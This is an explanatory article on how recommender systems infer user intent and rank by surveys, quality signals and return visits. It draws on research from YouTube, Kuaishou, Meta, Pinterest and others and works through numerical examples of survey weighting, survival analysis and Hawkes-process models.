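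An ordinary ranking might have filled all three slots with lessons. Stanford University's *Behavioral insights enhance AI-driven recommendations* reports that a version of the system that distinguished between users' desire for familiar creators and for new ones raised YouTube's daily active users by 0.05%. On a site with a billion daily users, that would be 500,000 people, and the researchers consider it one of the larger gains in the platform's recent experiments. Users' overall enjoyment also rose.

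However, calling what the model infers "intent" overstates what it can detect. Nobody asked the visitors what they intended. If someone watched a video by an unfamiliar creator, the training data recorded an intent to explore. By this method, a learner who came for a lesson but ended up watching solos would count as having intended to watch solos. Google's engineers also chose the list of intents, and they judged the system by whether people came back and whether they enjoyed it. The system therefore infers something about the user in order to reach an outcome that the operator set.

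Netflix has built a similar system that estimates whether someone wants, for example, a film or a game. Oh and Feng (2024) report in *IntentRec* that this improves predictions of what the person will engage with next. Again, predicting what people will do is different from knowing what they hope to get out of it.

### Pursuing no fixed outcome

Some goals can't be stated or inferred because the person doesn't have them yet. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley has spent two decades on search methods that might help in such cases. He calls a search open-ended if it branches out and keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely, as biological evolution does.

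In 2007 Stanley and his students launched Picbreeder, a website that shows visitors a set of images. When a visitor picks one, the program produces several altered copies, and the visitor picks again. Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) recounts that Stanley once chose an image that looked like an alien's face, and a few generations later it had turned into a racing car. Someone who set out to breed a car would probably have rejected the alien.

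Stanley and Joel Lehman later developed novelty search, a program that keeps whatever behaves differently from everything before it, whether or not it performs well. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) reports that when they tried it on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, the robots learned to walk, and on average walked better than robots from a program that selected for good walking. A program that rewards only progress discards odd movements that don't help yet, even those that would have led to a better gait.

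Stanley applied the idea to social media with Maven, a network he co-founded that attracted attention in 2024. It had no likes or follower counts. Software identified each post's topics and showed the post to people interested in them, and users could set how far to explore beyond their interests, according to ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?* Since a post usually touches on several topics, people kept finding new ones they could follow. In ETCentric's *New Social Network Maven Favors Serendipity Over Followers*, Stanley describes serendipity as "the opposite of finding something through objectives".

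Stanley has since moved on to Lila Sciences, a company that automates laboratory research, where in 2025 he began building a team to apply open-ended search to materials and medicines. Maven showed that a social network can run without popularity counts, but accounts of its launch are not evidence that its users were better off than they would have been elsewhere.

Novelty alone may not serve people well. A simulated robot can fall over ten thousand times without harm, but each useless recommendation wastes a person's time. Constant novelty can also leave people wanting more, and someone learning a chord change needs to repeat it. Stanley's field has a partial answer in quality-diversity methods, which look for the best option of each kind. Lila Sciences gives the example of listing the highest-rated restaurant at each price in each neighbourhood. A video site could likewise offer the best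 lesson for each style and level, and let the learner choose the style.

### Doesn't every ranking need a score?

A sceptic could say that no recommender is goal-open. Something has to go at the top of the page, so the software needs a rule for choosing it, and a rule that ranks some items above others is an objective. Sorting posts by date and selecting for novelty are both such rules.

This is correct about the software, since the slider experiment computed a weighted sum, as X's value model does. But on X, a user who is tired of arguments can only reply less often, which lowers the predicted probability of a reply without changing the weight the company gave to replies. With the sliders, the user can change the weights directly.

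| Design | What the user can change | What stays out of the user's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | The system's predictions, by behaving differently | Which actions count, and their weights |
| YouTube's intent model | The estimated intents, by behaving differently | The list of intents and the measure of success |
| Value sliders | The weights on 19 values | The list of values, and which posts X supplies |
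| Compass | Preferences in the user's own words | YouTube's own ranking |
| Maven | Interests, and how far to explore beyond them | The decision to have no likes or follower counts |

The reply therefore preserves the distinction between goal-directed and goal-open designs, but as a matter of degree. A design can still be goal-open in name only. If 99% of people never move a slider, the operator determines what they see by choosing its starting position. A legal right to switch feeds has the same limitation if few people use it.

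Control over the last step can also come too late to affect which items are available. The slider experiment reordered at most about 210 posts per feed, all of which X's own algorithm had already selected. If an engagement-based system leaves guitar lessons out of the candidates, no later setting can add them.

A harder test is whether the operator still serves a user's goal when doing so hurts its own metrics. Suppose the site lets the learner ask for one lesson and then a reminder to practise. Time on the site falls, so a company that judges new features by time spent will drop this one after a two-week trial, even if the ranking followed the learner's request faithfully. To keep the feature, the company would have to compare what happened with what the learner asked for, and count the early departure as a success.

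## Can a platform rank by what people say they value?

Most people never change their settings, but a platform can also ask them what they thought of a particular item. Many social networks and video apps show some users a short survey about a single post or video, train a model on the answers, and use its predictions to rank items for everyone. The platform still controls the ranking formula, but the answers add evidence that clicks and watch time don't provide.

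### From a few answers to a ranking

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. On about 0.5% of video views, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". It waits until the user has watched seven seconds or half the video. Users answer fewer than 2% of these surveys, so Kuaishou receives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

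Engineers then train a model to predict how each user would answer about each video. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's model, which uses information about the user, the video and its author. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that instead uses the main ranking system's existing predictions about the user's behaviour. This model only has to learn how those predictions relate to the survey answers, which presumably takes far less data.

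The prediction goes into the value model as one more term:

score = engagement score + w × predicted chance of a good answer

As with likes and comments, someone has to choose the weight w, and the survey can't supply it.

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a more cautious version that Meta tested. It raises a video's score by a fixed amount if the predicted chance of a good answer is above 76%, lowers it if the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At those thresholds, about 80% of the positive predictions and 60% of the negative ones were correct.

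### How good are the predictions?

Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform at a workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. If both followed a bell curve, a model this weak would pick the better of two random videos only 56% of the time. It could still improve a feed, because a recommender chooses from thousands of items. On the same assumption, the 1% of videos with the highest predictions would average about 0.5 SD above the mean in actual answers, or roughly the 70th percentile.

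Some models do better. Meta reports that when its survey model predicted that a video matched someone's interests, the person agreed 63% of the time, up from 48% with an earlier rule of thumb. The model also found 66% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45%. But several platforms at the workshop noted that a model's accuracy can vary by subject, for example between cats and politics, so they may need to collect extra survey answers on subjects where it does badly.

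The same person rarely answers questions about several videos, so it is hard to check whether these models capture an individual's taste. Yu and colleagues therefore tested theirs on likes, reports and dislikes. Li and colleagues similarly defend Kuaishou's questionnaire by showing that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying. Such agreement with behaviour shows that the answers aren't random, but it can't show that they improve on engagement data, because a survey that matched behaviour perfectly would add no new information.

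### The wording sets the goal

People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Asking whether a post was worth someone's time doesn't separate good posts from excellent ones, because that is an easy standard to meet. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

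Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on one platform in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They asked whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched the user's interests, and how likely the user was to return for more like it. Averaged by user and topic, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interest. The three questions therefore measure related but different things.

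The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time using other data alone, and 83% of the time when they added the answer about returning. The other two answers made no significant difference. The improvement helps a company that wants people to return, but a survey can serve the operator's goal without serving the user's, since people were asked only whether they expected to come back, not whether they would be glad they did.

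A platform can also choose its question strategically. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote. This may give the demotion more legitimacy, but users have not really chosen the goal.

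### Results from live tests

In 2020 Facebook began ranking political content partly by how it predicted users would answer its "worth your time" survey. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the survey didn't ask about accuracy. The result suggests that people often recognise poor political content when asked, even if they would have clicked on it.

More recent systems try to learn more from the few questionnaire answers available. A model trained on those answers together with billions of watch times will learn almost nothing from the answers. Kuaishou's system, EASQ, therefore adds a small branch that learns only from questionnaires and can't overwrite what the main model has learned from behaviour. A further training step pushes the main model to score a video the user preferred in the questionnaire above one the user liked less. Only the main model's score ranks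 videos, so the answers influence the ranking through training instead of through a separate term. Engineers still decide how much weight that training step gets.

*Uncertainty as Remedy*, a July 2026 follow-up by Shao, Yu and colleagues, addresses the gap between people's behaviour and their satisfaction, which it calls label bias. If someone watches one video to the end without liking it and likes another after a few seconds, the first ranks higher by watch time but lower by likes. The paper's method, UAME, estimates how uncertain each score is and gives such conflicting pairs more weight in training.

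Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the behavioural signals and the questionnaire. Behaviour is therefore least reliable where its signals conflict, and a platform could direct more of its surveys to those videos. With EASQ alone, the system put a video that the user had called satisfying in first place 48% of the time. Adding UAME raised this to 53%.

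The table shows the main results of live tests. Kuaishou tested EASQ in two parts of the app, and the EASQ figures are from the first.

| System | Answers and complaints | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's survey model (Yu and colleagues) | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% | No figure for the full system |
| EASQ, 7 days (Li and colleagues) | "Satisfied" +0.93%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% | Watch time +0.56%, retention +0.042% |
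| UAME added to EASQ, 7 days (Shao and colleagues) | No figure from the live test | Watch time +0.22%, retention +0.015% |
| Facebook Reels, over 10 million users (Meta) | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Likelihood of returning, 14 days (Bakhshi and colleagues) | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

Better survey answers are the weakest evidence here, because the models were trained to produce them. The drops in reports and dislikes are more convincing, because users gave that feedback without a survey prompting them. All of these results come from the companies' own researchers, and the tests with a stated length lasted two weeks or less.

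These companies all added surveys to rankings that still count clicks and watch time, and use went up where they measured it. The tests therefore show that ranking by engagement alone left room for improvement even by the companies' own standards, but not what a company would do if the survey term made people happier and reduced use. Researchers used Twitter users' ratings to simulate a feed ranked only by stated preference, but nobody has used that feed.

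### Interpreting engagement with one trusted signal

People tire of surveys, so researchers at Twitter tried to measure value from behaviour alone. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) started with one action whose meaning seems clear, which they called an anchor, and used it to interpret all the others. They applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications, with the "See less often" button as the anchor, because they assumed that nobody taps it on a notification they value.

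Suppose people tap the button on 2% of the notifications that they open but don't value, and never on ones they do value. The tap rate in any group of opened notifications then gives the share that people valued:

share valued = 1 − (tap rate in the group / tap rate for unvalued notifications)

If people tap the button on 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, the share they value is 1 − 0.1/2 = 95%. If they tap it on 0.7% of the notifications they only open, the share is 65%. Retweeting a notification is therefore much stronger evidence that someone values it than opening it is. Nobody had to set a weight for either action to get this result.

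Nobody can observe the 2% directly, so the researchers estimated it by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They describe this as a rough heuristic.

The method also requires a tap to mean the same thing whatever the user did before it. And among people who open notifications they don't value, those who reply must be as likely to tap the button as those who don't. Otherwise, a low tap rate among repliers could mean that they rarely use the button, not that they value what they reply to.

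An early version of the model did not account for people often opening a notification before deciding to reject it. Because opened notifications were rejected more often, the model treated most kinds of engagement as evidence against value. Once the researchers included this relationship, the results looked sensible. From a starting point of 50%, the probability that the user valued a notification rose to 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app raised the probability to 91% if the user had come from the phone's home screen, but only to 64% if the user was already in the app.

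The 93% for replies is hard to reconcile with what X later said about ragebait. People who reply angrily may not tap "See less often", because they want to see the next provocation. The model would then count their angry replies as a sign of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that the choice of anchor partly determines what "value" means, and they rejected likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They judged the model mainly by whether its results matched their expectations. They suggest comparing it with survey answers, which would be a stronger test, but did not do so.

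### Quality scores and approval across divides

A platform can also use signals such as quality scores, which are the same for every viewer and don't depend on one user's impulses. Google pays people to rate search results by written guidelines, YouTube uses a model to detect sensationalist videos, and Facebook has counted how much traffic a website attracts on its own.

Such scores are useful partly because very engaging content is often poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2019, in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. Of the posts and links in the most-viewed lists that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022, 60–80% failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

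Researchers can easily overstate the conflict between quality and engagement because they usually see only the posts that a platform chose to show. Suppose a feed shows every post that is very engaging or very good, and no others. The less engaging posts in the feed will then all be very good, so quality and engagement will appear to conflict even if they are unrelated across all posts. Workshop participants still thought a real conflict was common, especially for politics and health.

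A quality score doesn't show which of two good posts suits a particular reader, and someone has to define quality. Ranking by "diverse engagement" partly avoids the problem of defining quality by looking for approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 30% of left-wing readers and 2% of right-wing readers like one post, while 12% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 16% to 12%. A ranking that uses the lower of each post's two figures puts the second post first, at 12% to 2%.

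Facebook found in 2020 that comments with approval from across the political spectrum tended to be more respectful and helpful than comments popular with one side. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, uses a similar principle to select notes that correct or add context to posts. Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that the notes it selected were more helpful and better at correcting false information.

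These results concern comments and corrections, where agreement between opponents is a good sign. It is less clear whether the method works for a whole feed. On its own, the cross-party ranking that Stray and colleagues tested had no statistically significant effect on polarisation. They had not systematically validated the language model's judgements of what both parties would value, so the result may reflect poor predictions rather than a flaw in the idea.

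Diverse approval is also an imperfect measure of value. An accurate report that embarrasses one party may never win that party's approval, and a post that matters greatly to a small minority may not interest anyone else. Cat videos pass easily because people on the left and right both like them.

### Who answers?

Even when a platform surveys a random sample of users, those who respond are not a random subset. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that satisfied users of a large recommender system were more likely to respond. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore overestimate how satisfied users who don't respond are.

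The usual correction is to give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose a platform sends 1,000 surveys to frequent users and 1,000 to occasional ones. Frequent users answer 4% of the time, and 30 of their 40 answers are positive. Occasional users answer 1% of the time, and 5 of their 10 answers are positive. The raw result is 35 positive answers out of 50, or 70%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate makes a frequent user's answer count for 25 people and an occasional user's for 100, so the corrected figure is (30 × 25 + 5 × 100) / 2,000, or 62.5%.

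Traverse and colleagues report that ranking with corrected predictions increased satisfaction in live tests. TikTok uses the same correction, and Yu and colleagues found that it improved predictions most for people who rarely answer. But the correction accounts only for differences that appear in the platform's data. If two occasional users look identical in the data and only the satisfied one responds, no weighting will recover the other's view. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random.

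More surveys would not necessarily help, because people get tired of them and stop responding. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, proposes paying a panel of users to answer regularly, perhaps once a day. A panel would also show how the same person's opinion changes as the feed changes, which one-off answers from different people can't. But people who accept payment to rate videos may not be typical either.

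### Praising what one doesn't watch

Even people who answer carefully may describe the person they would like to be. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the two among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news and science posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

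The study can't show how common this gap is, because its final sample had 20 people and the researchers excluded anyone without a gap. They also defined the gap broadly. People qualified if they engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. But splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each only 1.25, so one coin is weak evidence that a person wanted to avoid such posts.

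In interviews, the same people built a feed for an imaginary user from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds differed more from a ranking by total engagement than random feeds did. The participants favoured trustworthy sources and included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users so that participants would feel less pressure to flatter themselves. But people may choose worthier reading for others than they would read themselves, so the exercise is better evidence of what young adults think a feed should contain than of what they would enjoy using.

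Platforms can reduce answers that flatter the user by asking indirectly, for instance by asking whether a post would make "people" angry instead of whether it made the user angry. They can also combine what people say with what they will watch. In the example below, the survey asks people who have watched something whether it was worth their time.

| | Chance of watching | Chance of a good answer, if watched | Sum, with answers counted double | Product |
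|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5% | 90% | 1.85 | 0.045 |
| Popular-science show | 40% | 60% | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Cat video | 70% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.14 |

The sum ranks the documentary first, although 95% of people would skip it. The product is the chance that someone will both watch an item and think it worthwhile, and it ranks the popular-science show first. This works only if the answers come from people who have seen enough to judge, which is a good reason for Kuaishou to wait before asking. But the survey then never reaches people who skipped a video they might have been glad to see.

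### Judging the whole feed

Ten videos can each be worth watching and still add up to a wasted evening, and a feed can contain nine good articles on the same subject. Surveys about single items won't detect either problem, so Partnership on AI recommends that systems rank whole feeds instead of separate items.

User-level surveys cover people's whole experience of a platform. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. The answers can reveal harm that automated classifiers miss, because whether a message feels like harassment may depend on who sent it. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common.

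These answers don't identify which items were responsible. One platform at the workshop suggested asking about a single session as a compromise. The answer would cover the mix of items, and a session is short enough for engineers to compare the answer with what the user saw.

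## How can a system optimise for people coming back?

Few people answer surveys, but a platform can observe whether each user comes back. Returning also seems to reflect a more considered choice than clicking, because someone who opens an app the next day usually does so without a tempting video already on the screen. Return visits also matter commercially, because people who have left see no advertisements and buy nothing.

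Platforms measure return in several ways:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Return time | Time from the end of one visit to the start of the next |
| Next-day or seventh-day retention | Share of users who visit again one day or seven days later |
| Daily, weekly or monthly active users | Number of people who visit at least once in the period |
| Churn | Share of previously active users who don't visit at all in a set period |

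A change can improve one of these measures without improving the others. Someone who used to check an app once each evening and now checks it ten times a day has a much shorter return time, but still counts as one daily active user.

### Why return is hard to train on

A ranker that predicts clicks gets feedback on every post it shows, but a system that optimises for return visits gets much less. If someone watches 200 videos in an evening and opens the app again the next afternoon, the system gets one piece of feedback on 200 decisions, most of a day late. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a person starts visiting more often, nobody can tell which recommendation was responsible. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues at Google, 2022) likewise describes return events as sparse and only weakly connected to any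 single recommendation.

Whether people come back also depends on things outside the platform's control, such as weekends and social events (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). The effect of a better ranking is tiny compared with this noise. By the standard sample-size formula, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 15 million people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in next-day retention from 60% to 60.05%.

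### Predicting when someone will return

A system can model the time until a user returns, but some users haven't returned yet, so they have no return time to learn from. Suppose ten people visited a shop's website a week ago. Six have come back, after two days on average, and four have not. Two days is too short an estimate for all ten because it ignores the four who have already been away for a week.

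Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, also counts the seven days those four have already waited. If the chance of returning is the same every day, the estimated rate is six returns divided by 6 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 40 days of waiting, or 0.15 returns a day. This gives an average wait of 6.7 days. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (Grob, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) combined this method with a neural network that learns from the raw sequence of a user's actions. On data from a large online shop, the combination distinguished returning from non-returning users better than either method alone.

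*Returning is Believing* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that uses predictions of return to choose what to show. It weighs the clicks expected now, the clicks expected from later visits, and how much it will learn from the choice. For example, readers shown sensational stories might click on 12% of visits and come back every three days, which gives 10 visits and 1.2 clicks per reader over 30 days. Readers shown more useful stories might click on only 9% of visits but come back every two days, which gives 15 visits and 1.35 clicks.

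The researchers proved that an algorithm that ignores whether users return keeps losing clicks at a steady rate, compared with the best possible choices. Their method's average loss shrinks toward zero over time. They also tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page. But return matters in this method only because it leads to more clicks, so the method is a longer-term way to maximise engagement rather than an alternative to it.

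### Reinforcement learning over many visits

Reinforcement learning trains a system on sequences of decisions, so an early choice can get credit for a much later result. Engineers still have to express return visits as a numerical reward, and the formula they choose affects which users' visits count most.

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com whose reward is the sum of clicks, scrolling and a constant divided by the time between visits. If the constant is one day, a user who returns after half a day earns the system 2 points, and one who returns after a week earns it 0.14. Shortening the gap from two hours to one adds 12 points, but shortening it from 14 days to seven adds only 0.07. The system therefore gains more by getting frequent visitors to return even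 sooner than by winning back people who are drifting away.

Kuaishou's system, which Cai and colleagues describe, minimises the gaps between visits directly. Each time the app requests more videos, the system chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each of eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments. It then picks six videos with an ordinary value model, using these weights instead of a fixed set.

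Each time a user returns, the system records the gap since they left. It learns to choose weights that minimise the sum of all future gaps, with each gap counting 95% as much as the one before. Gaps of 24, 12 and 6 hours give 24 + 11.4 + 5.4 = 40.8, while gaps of 10, 20 and 30 hours give 56.1. A system that minimised only the next gap would choose the second sequence, in which the user is losing interest.

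Several adjustments make this workable:

- The system divides each gap by a predicted gap, to reduce the influence of things it doesn't control.
- It trains separately on very active and less active users, because the very active ones would otherwise dominate.
- It gives less influence to old examples in which the current version would have acted differently.
- It also rewards watch time and interactions directly, because returns alone are too infrequent to learn from efficiently.

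A live test compared the new system with one whose weights came from a standard automatic search. After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily active users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. About half of the extra openings therefore came from people opening the app more times a day rather than from more people using it each day. Much of the improvement came between days 80 and 100, so a two-week test would have missed it. Because the system also rewarded watch time, the test doesn't show what a feed trained only to bring people back would look like.

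Xue and colleagues deal with the problem of credit differently. A person or a program compares two user histories, such as one in which visits become more frequent and one in which they become rarer, and marks the better one. A model then learns to assign a reward to each recommendation so that the better histories have higher totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two histories, the model's probability that the judge prefers the first is:

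P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. The method spreads credit for a late outcome over many recommendations, so the system gets feedback at every step. However, the preferences come from the judge rather than the user. In the paper's examples, the judge prefers whichever history shows growing activity.

### Surrogate rewards

A simpler solution is to find something that happens often and soon after a recommendation, and that predicts whether the user will come back. Engineers can then train an ordinary ranking model on this surrogate reward. Participants at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought the best candidates were actions that require effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author.

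Pinterest, where people save pictures called Pins to their own collections, has used return visits to saved Pins as a signal for ranking. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) counts a save as a success if the user returns to the Pin in their collection and taps it within a week, or scrolls past it there on the same day. About 9% of saves are followed by a tap within a week. A model predicts how likely a user is to save and revisit each Pin, and this prediction is added as a term in the ranking formula. In a two-month test with 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

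The test is better evidence than the correlation that led the researchers to choose this surrogate. People who revisited a saved Pin sooner used Pinterest on more days in the following month, but Jiang and colleagues note that this may be because active people revisit sooner.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still be a harmful target. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, demonstrate this with simulated notifications, where the real outcome is a purchase or booking weeks later. Their early signal equals the real outcome plus a bonus that depends on which of five messages the user received, and the worst message has the largest bonus. The signal correlates with the outcome at 0.77 across users, because people who go on to buy score higher than others who received the same message, but it ranks the five messages in exactly the reverse of their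 true order. A system that maximises the signal therefore picks the worst message and gets 50% fewer purchases than one that picks at random.

The researchers, who work at the services marketplace Thumbtack, found a correlation of −0.80 across the five messages of a real notification system, although five messages are too few to be conclusive. A platform that wants to use comments as a surrogate should therefore check that the versions of its feed that get more comments also bring more people back, and not only that people who comment more return more.

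Some engagement may drive people away. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "tolerance" to describe someone clicking out of curiosity, realising the item is not for them, and carrying on for a while anyway. A standard ranker counts this as a success. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents said such experiences repeatedly wasted their time and frustrated them. When a video platform with millions of users stopped treating signs of tolerance as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. That is a large gain for this field, though it is the best result from several deployments.

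### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a broader set of surrogates that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications. They begin with the objective they would ideally maximise:

retention objective = expected value of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

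Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back or stays active within a set time after recommendation t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and sets the weight of later recommendations.

Pinterest can't train on this directly, so it replaces each Rₜ with a prediction about the rest of the visit. Tapping a Pin opens a larger view with related Pins below it, and users often go from one Pin to the next. The paper calls this a "rabbit hole". The replacement is:

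downstream reward = P(tap) × expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here rᵢ is the value of the user's action at step i after the tap. Saves, downloads and screenshots have a positive value, while opening another Pin or leaving has none. Suppose a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. If users tap a kitchen photo 20% of the time and then save something at the second and fourth steps, its reward is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.729) = 0.33. If they tap a celebrity photo 40% of the time, and half of those taps lead to a save at the first step and the rest lead to none, its reward is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The kitchen photo ranks higher despite getting half as many taps.

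To find out which actions to reward, the researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers used a model to predict who would do so from what people did on the day between the two periods. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model picked the right one 65–70% of the time.

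Simple counts of activity were misleading because people who see more Pins also click on more of them and encounter more subjects. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of Pins seen and each person's usual behaviour, frequent clicking and light browsing across many subjects predicted less sustained use, while saves and deeper exploration still predicted more.

Pinterest tested three kinds of reward in its home feed, in experiments that each covered 1.5% of traffic for about a month:

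| Reward | What the system counts | Successful visits | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Downloads and screenshots later in the visit | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Shallow taps (a penalty) | Pins that users open and abandon almost at once, with no useful action afterward | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | Engagement with Pins unlike the user's existing interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A successful visit is one with at least one action such as a save, search or tap, so the table mostly measures engagement. There is less direct evidence on whether people come back. Weekly active users rose by 0.1% with the reward for deeper sessions, and by about 0.11% when Pinterest added downstream rewards to its notifications.

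Wang and colleagues also found that people returned about two hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Rewarding a system for longer sessions is also risky, because content that people find hard to stop consuming lengthens sessions too.

Pinterest's first penalty for shallow taps applied to any tap shorter than one second. The home feed's overall results improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less regular users, for whom a tap of more than half a second often led to something useful. Pinterest lowered the threshold to half a second for these users, and the trends turned positive for both regular and less regular users.

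### Separating utility from moreishness

These methods count a return as a success whatever brought the person back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), researchers at Meta, instead use the timing of returns to try to infer how much users benefit. The paper adopts the impulsive and reflective selves from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, calling them System 1 and System 2. It assumes that a session that appeals to impulse creates an urge to reopen the app that soon wears off, while a useful session gives the user a lasting reason to come back.

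The model describes the rate at which a user opens the app at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

The base rate, μ, covers visits that no earlier session prompted. The sum runs over all past visits, with s the time of each. The first term in the brackets is the effect of a session's moreishness and the second is the effect of its utility. Each α is the average number of further visits that a session directly triggers through that effect, and each β is how quickly the effect fades. The model assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of moreishness fades faster. The model is a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use for earthquakes, because an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

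Take a session with α₁ = 0.6 and β₁ = 2 per day for moreishness, and α₂ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.1 per day for utility. (The paper limits each α to 0.5 so that their sum can't exceed 1. Here the sum is 0.9, so the process is still stable.)

| Time since the session | Moreishness adds, in visits per day | Utility adds, in visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 1 day | 0.162 | 0.027 |
| 7 days | 0.000001 | 0.015 |
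| **Total visits triggered** | **0.6** | **0.3** |

Utility has a larger effect than moreishness from just under two days onward, so a visit a week later is much more likely to reflect utility than one an hour later. But moreishness still triggers twice as many visits in total. A platform that counts returns, even over a month, would therefore mostly count visits triggered by moreishness.

The difference grows because each extra visit can trigger others. In the long run, a feed averages μ/(1 − α₁ − α₂) visits a day. With a base rate of 0.3, a feed of sessions like the one above gets 0.3/0.1 = 3 visits a day. A less moreish feed with more utility (α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 0.5) gets 0.3/0.3 = 1. Agarwal and colleagues warn that maximising daily active users could reward moreish sessions in this way, and suggest ranking items by their estimated utility alone.

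Adding up utility over time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If α₂ also measures the utility of each session, as it does in the paper's simulations, the moreish feed provides 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 a day and the other feed provides 0.5. The moreish feed has the higher total unless the measure of utility already subtracts the value of what the user could have done instead.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of tastes and fading speeds can produce a given pattern of effects on later visits. They also prove that maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, converges on the correct values as data accumulate. Both results require that the two effects fade at different speeds, that the user's sessions are varied enough to reveal their tastes, and that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders violate the last condition whenever they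 adapt to a user's history of visits.

The theorems show that a platform could separate a fast-fading influence from a slow-fading one. Treating the slow one as utility is an assumption, and a lasting habit would look the same. The model also cannot represent a session so bad that it makes the user less likely to return, because neither α can be negative.

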